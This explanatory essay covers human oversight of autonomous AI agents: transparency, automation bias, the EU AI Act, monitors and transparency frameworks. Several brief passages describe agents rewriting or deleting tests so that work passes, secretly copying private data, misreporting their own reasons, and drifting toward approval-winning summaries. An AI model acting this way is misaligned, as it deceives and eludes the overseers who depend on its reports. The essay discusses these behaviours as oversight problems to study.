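# Inspecting and understanding autonomous agents: why human oversight depends on it and how it is measured

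## What it means to oversee an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps without a person approving each one. These agents write software, carry out errands on websites and steer vehicles with no one on board. Oversight means monitoring an agent's work with the ability and authority to correct or stop it. The overseer may be a user, a control-room operator or a reviewer who sees only the finished product. Much of the vocabulary of oversight comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Its researchers began studying oversight in process plants and cockpits decades before language models could do office work.

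Coding agents are now an everyday example of the problem. They take a request in plain language, edit a program's files, run the program and return the result. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. It also reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

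### From noticing to intervening

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that turns a club member's charges into a running balance. Approved charges should increase the balance, refunds should reduce it, and cancelled charges should leave it unchanged. The developer answers email while the agent works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched their agents at work. The developer returns to finished code and a message that all checks have passed, but the code ignores refunds. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted this defect in a task for programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. A mistake that experimenters put into an agent's work to see whether people catch it is usually called a seeded error.

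To deal with the fault, the developer must first notice that something is wrong. No check has failed, so the developer has to suspect that the checks leave something uncovered and then test that suspicion, for example by entering a charge of 40 and a refund of 40 and seeing whether the balance comes to zero. Next, the developer has to diagnose the fault. The agent may have overlooked one line of the brief, or it may have read the whole brief as excluding refunds, in which case other parts of the morning's work are suspect as well. The developer must then decide whether to accept the code, repair it by hand, send it back with a clearer request, or take the agent off the job. Finally, the developer has to intervene before the function goes live and members receive wrong bills.

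*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which describes an oversight tool for programmers, mentions only monitoring and intervening in its definition of human oversight. Diagnosis and decision should be listed separately because people can fail at these steps too. Someone can run a test that exposes a fault but misread the result, or read it correctly and choose the wrong remedy.

The time an overseer has depends on the work. A code change can usually wait a day before release, but an agent with permission to delete files may leave no time to intervene. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded that when an industrial failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response has to deal with it. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

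### What the overseer can get at, follow and foresee

Inspectability is how fully an overseer can access what the agent did, is doing and plans to do, and the evidence it used. Today's agents provide this mostly through a trace, a record of plans, actions, reasons and sometimes screenshots. Understandability is how well the overseer can grasp what the agent is doing and why from the trace and the rest of the interface. Predictability is how well the overseer can foresee the agent's next actions and errors. Barshi illustrates how these affect supervision with the example of a person who must mind a coffee machine through the night. The machine would need to give some indication of its state, and the person would need to know the sequence of states well enough to tell when the next change is due and what might prevent it.

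An agent can have one of these properties and lack another. If the billing agent logs every file it opened, every command it ran and every draft it discarded, the developer can inspect everything and may still have no idea why the refunds are missing, because the answer is somewhere in several thousand lines. The code itself can also become too long for people to read through. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) relays one programmer's report that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. People don't normally read logs from end to end either. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), users came to the trace with a particular question and looked for the passage that answered it, so a complete log helps them only if they can find that passage.

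An agent might disclose no reasons but have dropped negative amounts in each of its last ten tasks. Its developer could not explain this but would know what to test on the eleventh. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) tie prediction more closely to understanding in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*. In their example, a rescue robot discloses that it will save children first because they are the most vulnerable, and its human partner can infer where it will search next. Both a pattern of behavior and a disclosed reason allow predictions, but the pattern is a weaker basis in one respect, because a person who knows only the pattern cannot tell when it will stop.

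People can also understand an agent's behavior without being able to predict it. A developer may fully understand afterward why the agent chose one design over another, then repeat the request and get a different design.

All this assumes that the agent's account of itself is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the behaviour. But one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent was confidently wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time.

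### Two meanings of "transparent"

Transparency is the information an agent or its interface gives the overseer about how the agent works. Human-factors researchers use the word in two opposite ways, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into" in their systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In the seeing-through sense, a transparent system seems absent. If a remote robot arm has no perceptible delay and its gripper gives good feedback, the operator handles distant objects as though no machine stood in between. In the seeing-into sense, a transparent system is conspicuous and shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

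A designer who pursues one kind of transparency may destroy the other. A coding agent that is transparent in the see-through sense would let the developer ask for something and get it, without showing a plan, a log or intermediate files. Many users would enjoy that, but an overseer needs that material for diagnosis, so oversight calls for transparency in the sense of seeing into the agent.

Even in that sense, transparency belongs to the design, and what people make of it is a separate matter. Verhagen and colleagues draw this line sharply. Disclosing that the robot will search the kitchen, and adding that its sensors show two trapped people there, are things the system does, whatever its partner happens to think. How much the partner then knows depends on that person's background and state of mind. (They reserve "transparency" for the bare disclosure and call the added reason "explainability";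 the broader usage, which covers both, is the more convenient one for agents whose traces mix the two.)

Perceived transparency is how inspectable, understandable and predictable people say an agent is. Their ratings may not match how much they understand or how much information the interface gives them. A developer could rate a neat summary of the billing work, with a green tick beside each item, as very clear without learning anything about refunds from it. A designer could also add a good deal of information to the interface without changing the ratings.

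Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will do what is needed in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behavior, whether a person accepts or rejects the agent's work. A developer with a deadline may release code from an agent they distrust, and a developer who trusts the agent completely may still read every line because their employer requires it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability in each situation.

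People easily confuse relying on an agent with trusting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users moved towards approving the agent's actions automatically but also interrupted it more often. The first change suggests more reliance on the agent and the second suggests less. The explanation that users' trust grew is an inference, since they might equally have learnt which moments need attention.

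### Why supervising is harder than it looks

Bainbridge argued that in process plants and on flight decks, watching a machine work can be harder than doing the work. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the rest and take over when it fails. She called these consequences ironies because they are the opposite of what the designers expect.

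An operator's skill at manual control fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only been watching may control the process like a novice, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades as well, and classroom theory does not replace it. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Programmers have begun to worry about something similar. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how freely a coding agent may act, 12 of 21 experienced users said that losing their own understanding of the code was among their leading concerns.

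An overseer who has to step in also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing. Operators who controlled a process manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must take over immediately has to make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without registering them. A more basic problem is that the operator must verify the work of a system the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. No person can check a fast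 computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, so the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge thought this was impossible if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place.

Automatic control can also mask a fault by compensating for it. When a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, the autopilot lowered the left wing to correct for the loss, and the crew saw no sign of trouble. Once they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. The billing function's failure is not obvious, because its checks pass, and a coding agent may even rewrite the tests people use to judge it.

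Not all of this applies outside the control room. Bainbridge drew on studies of processes that keep running whether or not anyone is ready, while a developer who reviews finished code can stop, rerun the program and undo the change. The half-hour limit on vigilance matters little for that kind of review, but faded skill, a missing picture of the current state and faults hidden behind normal readings are directly relevant.

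Later researchers called part of this difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people perform worse when they have to act after automation has reduced them to monitors. The problem is largely a loss of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, traces the loss to lapses in monitoring, changes in the feedback a person receives, and passive instead of active processing. The returning developer is an example of all three: the developer was paying attention to the email, the interface condensed an hour's work into a paragraph, and reading code engages a person less than writing it.

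Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, as when the agent proposes deleting a failing refund test as out of date and the developer agrees even though the brief is open on the next screen. It is also associated with errors of omission, in which the person looks no further because the system raises no alarm. Slides from the National Academies sort such failures by the person's level of awareness. Some people stop watching the process and do not notice the fault. Others notice it but do not understand what the automation is doing, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. The slides put an Air France crash over the Atlantic in this second group. Training and sensible procedures reduce the damage but do not eliminate it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown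 University's CSET, concludes from three case studies that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident or error.

Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes an automation conundrum in which, as a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators know less about what is happening and are less likely to be able to take over when needed. According to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), complacency, excessive trust and boredom all contribute, and all get worse as the automation improves. Bainbridge had already suggested a practical consequence, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

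Despite the conundrum, a more reliable agent can still be safer, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent gets one task in five wrong, and its overseer, who sees errors every day, misses three in ten of them. Undetected errors then remain in 600 of every 10,000 tasks. A better agent gets one task in 500 wrong, but its overseer is out of practice and misses nine errors in ten, which leaves undetected errors in 18 of every 10,000 tasks. Errors have become 100 times rarer and undetected errors about 33 times rarer, so the overseer's loss of practice cancels only part of the improvement. However, the overseer now contributes less, and if the rare errors are also the more serious ones, the better agent could do more harm overall.

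It is less certain how steeply awareness falls in real workplaces. Models of levels of automation predict how people behave as a machine takes over more of a task. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the criticism that these models may not describe operators in complex systems, and they want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations.

Van de Merwe and colleagues raise the possibility that transparency is a "free lunch" that would ease the conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation. Bainbridge had considered an early form of this idea, a display of target values to help operators check the automatic controller. She objected that nobody would watch the display if the controller hardly ever failed.

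## Why overseers need to understand the agent, and the case against

Designers have little reason to make an agent transparent if its overseer can do the job without knowing how it works. Supporters of transparency argue that every overseer needs this knowledge, both to carry out each step of oversight and to be responsible for the machine's work.

### The argument

Each step of oversight requires some knowledge of the agent. A developer can't test every case, so to notice that the billing function ignores refunds, they need some idea of what the agent tends to get wrong or what its checks leave out. To diagnose the fault, the developer has to find out how the agent interpreted the brief. To choose a remedy, they have to predict what the agent will do next, because a clearer request helps only if the agent is likely to follow it. Even stopping the agent safely requires knowing what it is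 doing, since stopping it partway through a change to the members' records could leave half of them in the old format and half in the new.

The argument then turns to responsibility. Suppose the club has made the developer responsible for its billing. A developer who cannot tell what the agent did or is about to do still holds that role and takes the blame, but cannot use its authority sensibly. If that is right, oversight requires inspecting and understanding the agent, and a company that does not provide for both has appointed an overseer in name only.

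Much of the disagreement is about the usually unstated premise that the overseer gets this knowledge by looking into the agent. It could instead come from years of work with the same tool, a colleague's warning or thorough tests.

### Knowledge as one condition among four

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. Part of their answer is "epistemic access", which they define as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. For an overseer, this includes knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. The knowledge need not be perfect. On this definition, someone who does not know why a factory robot has sped up may still know enough if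 they can see that it is about to hit a colleague and know which button stops it.

Sterz and colleagues add three other conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects, which an overseer with a broken stop button may lack. The second is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, such as watching self-driving vehicles that hardly ever go wrong. The third is fitting intentions. A racist overseeing a university's admissions software could understand it perfectly and use that understanding to move applicants of colour down the list.

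Understanding is therefore necessary for oversight but not sufficient. A developer who sees exactly why the refunds are missing achieves nothing without permission to hold back the release. The conditions also affect one another. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may choose not to override it if they expect to have no good explanation. A developer who suspects a fault but cannot say what it is would be in that position, so poor understanding can keep overseers from using powers they formally have. Intentions are harder for a designer to influence, although *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

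The premise about responsibility follows from the same analysis. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who lacks epistemic access is therefore not morally responsible, even if oversight is their job. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this as a legal definition, so a court might still find that person liable. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some evidence of how people feel in such a position. In its experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, and felt less knowledgeable, than participants who had a choice. This supports the argument only loosely, since the groups differed in the choice they had, and those without a choice may have felt less knowledgeable without knowing less.

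Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is sufficient, because the answer varies with the system and the stakes. That is reasonable, but it means a designer cannot tell from the argument alone what to show the overseer.

### Lawmakers and developers who have adopted it

The European Union has written much of this argument into its AI Act. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems (providers) to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Each system's instructions must state its expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

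*Article 14* in the European Commission's text requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
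- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Sterz and colleagues, who examined a near-final version of the Act, matched most of this list to their own conditions. Understanding and interpretation belong to epistemic access, while overriding and stopping the system require causal power and self-control. Their remaining condition, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent in the law. They also objected that the list in Article 14 never mentions a system's input, which an overseer may need to understand as much as its output. Article 13 partly fills that gap by requiring the instructions to specify the input data "when appropriate".

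The wording suits systems that make recommendations better than systems that act. Three of the five items concern "output", and an agent can do damage long before it has any output to interpret. Oversight of agents therefore depends mostly on monitoring and the stop button. The provider also only has to enable people to understand the system, and could do so without checking whether any particular overseer does understand it.

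Neither article applies yet. The duties for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A coding agent working on a club's accounts would probably fall outside the high-risk class, so for many everyday agents the developers' own commitments matter more.

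OpenAI adopted the idea early, in its 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. The paper defines agentic AI systems as those that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision", and lists "Legibility of Agent Activity" among the practices for keeping them safe and accountable. It lists automatic monitoring and requiring approval for some actions as separate practices.

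Later guidance from developers seems to emphasise control more than inspection, at least as its critics describe it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) emphasises the user's initial instructions and the moments when the agent turns back to the user. They add that Salesforce and Amazon Web Services discuss the role of the human in the loop but not how people behave over long sessions. If the agent decides when to consult its user, the user's chance of noticing a problem depends on whether the agent has detected it. For example, the billing agent would not have asked about refunds if it had read the brief as excluding them.

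### Judging the agent by its results

Many software developers would reply that they judge code by whether it works. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people should take full responsibility for the tests. If the tests captured exactly what the product's designers wanted, the team could treat the code as a black box and have an agent regenerate it whenever the requirements changed. This approach is attractive because test results are quicker to review than code and do not depend on the agent's account of its own reasoning. It can also be reasonable to rely on something one does not understand. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody has fully explained, because trials show that they work.

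But a drug trial tests the same compound that patients later take, whereas a coding agent produces something new for each request, so someone has to think of new tests each time. The billing code passes its tests because whoever wrote them left out refunds. A developer who knows that this agent tends to drop negative amounts would know to add a test for refunds. Understanding the agent therefore helps even when overseers rely on tests instead.

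Results also don't show everything the agent did during the task. Mitchell and colleagues list actions an agent may take along the way, such as deleting files, making private data public or carrying out unauthorised payments. The agent could write the billing function flawlessly and still copy the members' bank details to an outside server while doing so, and no test of the function would reveal this. Testing the agent thoroughly beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a system designed to work without step-by-step instructions, and that reliable coverage would cost more than most deployers can afford.

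Other people can also depend on the overseer's understanding. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line that an agent writes for serious projects. The developer's colleagues rely on them to know exactly how the code works when making decisions about connecting it to a larger system.

Still, the objection holds for some work. Another developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, and closer inspection would probably have added little. An overseer can manage with very little knowledge of how an agent works when the task is small, the tests cover what matters, and the agent can't touch anything else. The claim that every step of oversight takes knowledge of the agent should therefore be qualified, because the amount needed depends on how fully people can check the results and how much damage the agent can do before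 there are results to check.

### More activity than anyone can read

An overseer may agree that an agent's steps matter but have too many to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered about 1,200 agents that had sent over 70,000 messages and files, so much data that the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". At that volume, making traces easier to read makes little difference, because nobody will read them. It would be better to have automated monitors inspect everything and people handle the exceptions. Banks handle card fraud in a similar way, with software scanning every payment and staff investigating the suspicious ones.

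Sterz and colleagues see merit in this kind of division. They say that preselecting outputs can improve epistemic access. In hiring, for instance, a tool could set aside the applicants whom the AI had obviously assessed fairly, leaving the overseer with far fewer cases. They also describe conformal prediction, in which a classifier produces a set of labels that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set holds a single label, that label is accepted automatically, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set.

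Under a 95% guarantee, up to one set in twenty may lack the correct label, and a person who must choose from the set cannot correct the error. An agent's work is also rarely a choice among labels. For example, nobody could list all the possible ways to write a billing function.

A monitor without such a guarantee poses a harder problem, because the overseer sees only the actions the monitor flags. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 200, including 16 of the harmful ones. A person who judges all 200 correctly still lets four harmful actions through. The person would have to search the 9,800 actions the monitor passed to discover that it misses any, and a random sample of 100 would have only about a 4% chance of containing one of the four. Planting errors deliberately would test the monitor faster, but whoever plants them has to know what sort of errors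 these agents make.

Adding a second AI system as a check raises the same issue. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers were similar. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and someone has to check whether they do.

Software should do most of the reading, as the objection says, but people still need to understand the agent. Someone must set up the monitor, look for its blind spots and decide whether a flagged action, such as deleting a database table, was a legitimate part of the task. Monitors also depend on inspectability, since they can check only what the agent's operators record. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents* considers both activity logs and real-time monitoring, and how the companies that run agents for users could implement them.

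### Whether human review is worth having

Overseers may need to understand an agent to oversee it, but gaining that understanding may not be worth the effort if oversight achieves little. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This suggests that if a company's AI system outperforms its staff, pairing it with a staff member will make the results worse.

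Sterz and colleagues report further reasons for doubt. Some people trust a system too much and miss its errors, while others trust it too little and overrule it when it is right. Training and confidence scores help, but inconsistently. Bainbridge's objection also applies, because the overseers are often the experts the system is supposed to outperform. Critics suspect that the overseer may mainly serve to make an imperfect system look legitimate.

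However, beating the better of the two partners is a demanding standard, and an overseer can be useful without meeting it. Suppose an AI system gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right and makes 45 minor errors and five severe ones. An overseer catches four of the severe errors but also wrongly reverses ten good decisions, each time causing a minor error. The pair gets only 944 decisions right, but it makes one severe error instead of five, along with ten more minor ones. If a severe error is more than two and a half times as bad as a minor one, the overseer has reduced the total harm.

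*Don't blame me* draws a similar distinction. Limits on what the overseer can know may matter less when oversight is mainly meant to improve performance, but designers should give priority to the overseer's knowledge and ability to affect what happens when the purpose is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes.

This reply assumes that overseers catch the severe errors, which the arithmetic cannot show. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators spotted automated systems' mistakes, but they describe the overall evidence as mixed. Some critics therefore want evidence that people can oversee AI systems before any rule requires them to. That demand seems fair, and it is compatible with the argument for understanding, which is only that understanding is necessary for successful oversight, not that it is sufficient.

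### Information that reassures without informing

Another worry is that transparency may do harm. An overseer who is shown a tidy plan, a list of completed steps and a paragraph of reasons may conclude that all is well without checking any of it, while one who sees none of the agent's work at least knows that they haven't checked it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust, since users rarely examine them closely and the explanations may be wrong. They cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

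Some of the developers in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues behaved much as this objection predicts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done and judged the work by the plan. One would glance at the agent's stated reasons and its summary of changes, and was satisfied when the work matched what the agent had said. That comparison can expose an agent that departs from its own account, but not one that has misunderstood the task and describes its misunderstanding accurately. (Studies of people overseeing current agents also find that traces can give false assurance.)

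Information can mislead even a careful person through anchoring, in which the first figure or suggestion they see influences their later judgements. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a judge who sees a software estimate that a defendant is likely to reoffend becomes more likely to reach the same conclusion and to notice facts that support it.

Supporters can correctly answer that overseers need knowledge, which a display does not provide if it leaves them misinformed. But they can then no longer infer "designers should show them more" from "overseers need to understand the agent". A designer who accepts this answer must find out what people learn from a display and make sure that the display is faithful.

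The order in which overseers see information may matter as much as the amount. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers form their own judgment before they see the system's output. They note that forcing people to think first seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although people then like the system less. Before opening the agent's summary, the developer of the billing function might write down what a charge of 40 and a refund of 40 should leave on the account.

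### Agents that wear out their overseers

The most far-reaching objection is that overseeing an agent makes people worse at the job, even if they have good information and want to use it. Mitchell and colleagues argue this in a position paper. An agent's user has to pursue a goal, grant permissions, check the agent's accuracy and foresee the consequences of its actions, all at once. After many requests for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Their skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned, and newcomers who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire them.

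Mitchell and colleagues then describe how this might affect the agents. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by users' behaviour, including how often users disapprove. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, further training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which overseers can approve with even less thought. This could happen without anyone intending it, and it would especially damage the case for transparency, because the displays meant to inform the overseer would gradually become better at winning approval.

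The evidence is uneven. Users' own reports and decades of research on automation support the concerns about fatigue and fading skills. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people using language models, but those people were writing essays rather than overseeing agents, and they treat the result as initial evidence. The feedback loop is plausible, but they label it "potential" and do not measure it in any deployed agent.

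Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to overseeing agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. They accept that better tools and explanations would help, but they think no interface can fully deal with the fatigue of long sessions, so employers have to act as well. They propose that employers give overseers breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them practise regularly without the agent, and avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the work is approved. Developers could have agents request approval only for decisions that need human judgement and group related changes into a single review.

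The paper acknowledges that some of these measures have drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and tracking how long a reviewer spends on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance.

The objection is a weak argument against understanding, though. Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". They add that this ability is not permanent. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the way people work with agents can erode self-control and epistemic access, so an overseer who once met every condition may later stop meeting them.

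### Which claims are open to testing

Experiments cannot settle the claim about responsibility, because it is about when it is fair to hold a person responsible. The rest of the argument consists of predictions about what people will notice, understand and do, and these could be false.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People who can inspect an agent's work catch more of its errors than people who see only the results. | Both groups miss equally many seeded errors, even where the tests do not cover them. |
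| People who understand an agent diagnose its faults better and choose better remedies. | Scores on a test of understanding have no relation to the quality of diagnoses or remedies. |
| Showing people more about an agent improves their understanding of it. | People who see more rate the agent as clearer but answer questions about it no better. |
| Knowledge of the agent helps people supervise an automated monitor. | People who know the agent well find no more of the monitor's misses than people who don't. |
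| The benefits last. | An advantage that appears in the first hour has gone after several weeks of use. |

An experiment on the first of these claims has to include correct work as well as faulty work. Otherwise a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

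## Deciding what the agent must show, and checking that it is true

Before anyone can test whether a display helps overseers, someone has to decide what it shows. It is better to start by listing the decisions an overseer has to make, and what they need to know to make each one well, than to start from whatever the agent can easily record.

### From decisions to information

Suppose an employee in Vienna asks an agent to book a work trip. She and a colleague, Ines, are meeting a client in Madrid at 10:00 on Thursday 12 November. They want refundable flights out on Wednesday evening and home on Thursday, and a hotel near the client's office, and they want to spend no more than €700 each. The agent may search for and hold seats and rooms, but it must ask her before paying.

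She mainly has to decide whether to approve the payment, and for that she needs the itinerary, the price and the ticket conditions. She also has to decide whether to correct her request, which depends on how the agent understood it. If the hotel is wrong, she can give the agent another instruction or book a room herself. The better choice depends on whether the agent lacked a fact or handled the facts badly. She may want to stop the agent partway, so she needs to know which reservations it is already holding. The order in which the agent opened the airlines' websites would not change any of these decisions, so it can stay in the log.

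*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives a systematic way to do this for robots. The designer breaks the task into small parts and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each part requires. The designer then rates how reliably the robot could do each part and how much a person could help, and does the same with the roles reversed. Where help is possible and worth supporting, the designer works out what the person and the robot must be able to see, predict and direct.

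Johnson and colleagues' simplest example is a robot that can steer around obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive over one. A person can judge this for the robot if they can see the obstacle, the robot reliably asks before it goes on, and their answer changes what it does. A picture and a yes-or-no question are therefore enough. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to aim for sufficient information, since too much can be as big a problem as too little.

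They used the method in a simulated disaster-response contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it, but the robot couldn't tell whether it had gripped the hose, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the script with a preview of each movement. A failed step still meant starting again, so they also let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the contest's five hose runs, the operator intervened in half of about 50 scripts. Eight scripts failed anyway, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

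The team finished first, scoring 52 to the runner-up's 39. This is weak evidence for the method, because the teams differed in many other ways, and Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. The script incident is more instructive, because the team had automated a step without asking who would notice if it went wrong.

### Schemes for what to show

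Johnson and colleagues design for observability, predictability and directability. A team member is observable if others can see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It is predictable if its actions are regular enough for others to rely on when planning their own. It is directable if it can direct others' behaviour and take direction from them, through commands or something as slight as a warning. An earlier paper, *How to make automated systems team players*, covers only observability and directability, and includes seeing what the agent will do next under observability.

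Directability gives the overseer what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Designing for it means that a screen that shows a mistake must also offer a way to correct it. However, the three words do not specify which facts to put on the screen, so designers have to work those out again for every task.

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model offers a ready-made list. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2014, borrowing its structure from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting). As *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes it, the agent gives its operator the following:

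- **Level 1:** its current state, goals, intentions and plans
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it projects, the likelihood of success or failure, and how uncertain these projections are

One display built on the model is for a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Level 1 shows the soldier the mule's location, goal and remaining resources. Level 2 adds an icon for the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. Level 3 adds its predicted resource use and arrival time. In the version that shows uncertainty, a hazy area surrounds the icon of a hazard whose exact position is unknown.

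In Endsley's theory, people build each level of awareness on the one below, but a designer can supply any level of transparency without the others. Bhaskara (2017) notes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Experiments that compare the levels have produced conflicting results about how much each one helps.

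The 2018 paper also extends the model to communication in both directions. The person shares goals, reasoning and expectations with the agent, each side keeps the other informed of its part in a shared task, and the agent revises its plan when it learns something new. For example, an operator who sees that a plan accounts for three constraints might know that one no longer matters and tell the agent to ignore it. The extension suits agents that can use what people tell them, such as language-model agents, which take instructions in ordinary sentences. But a user can't tell from an acknowledgement whether the agent understood an instruction, so two-way transparency should include how the agent interpreted it.

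Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, sorts the information by subject. Four of his categories concern what the robot should convey about itself and its surroundings. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the general principles by which it deals with humans. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. For instance, a user who sees a rescue drone hovering over one spot will suspect a fault if they think it is returning to base, but will leave it alone if they know it is checking a victim for signs of life. The analytical model explains how the robot makes decisions. A user who knows it combines satellite images with data from ground sensors can take over when an enemy has tampered with the sensors. The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

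Lyons adds two categories for what the robot should convey about its human partner. The teamwork model sets out who is responsible for what, and the human state model covers the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. He suggests that a robot might recommend more autonomy for itself when its user is overloaded. This is a doubtful remedy for an overseer, since the agent would gain freedom when the person is least able to watch it. If the work can wait, pausing the agent would be safer.

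His most practical suggestion is to use training to teach users what a robot is for and how it makes decisions, which leaves the display free for the task at hand. This works less well for agents whose developers replace the underlying model every few months, because what users learned about the old model's behavior may not be true of the new one.

### What these schemes miss in language-model agents

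The designers of the mule knew in advance what it could do and what its users could ask of it, but a language-model agent receives a hastily typed request, fills in the gaps, looks things up and sometimes changes the plan. An overseer therefore also needs to know what the agent assumed where the instructions were incomplete, what it failed to find, and where it departed from the instructions. In the table below, the agent's plan for Madrid contains a different error at every stage, and the traveller cannot detect any error from the rows above it.

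| Information | What the traveller sees | Error she can now notice |
|---|---|---|
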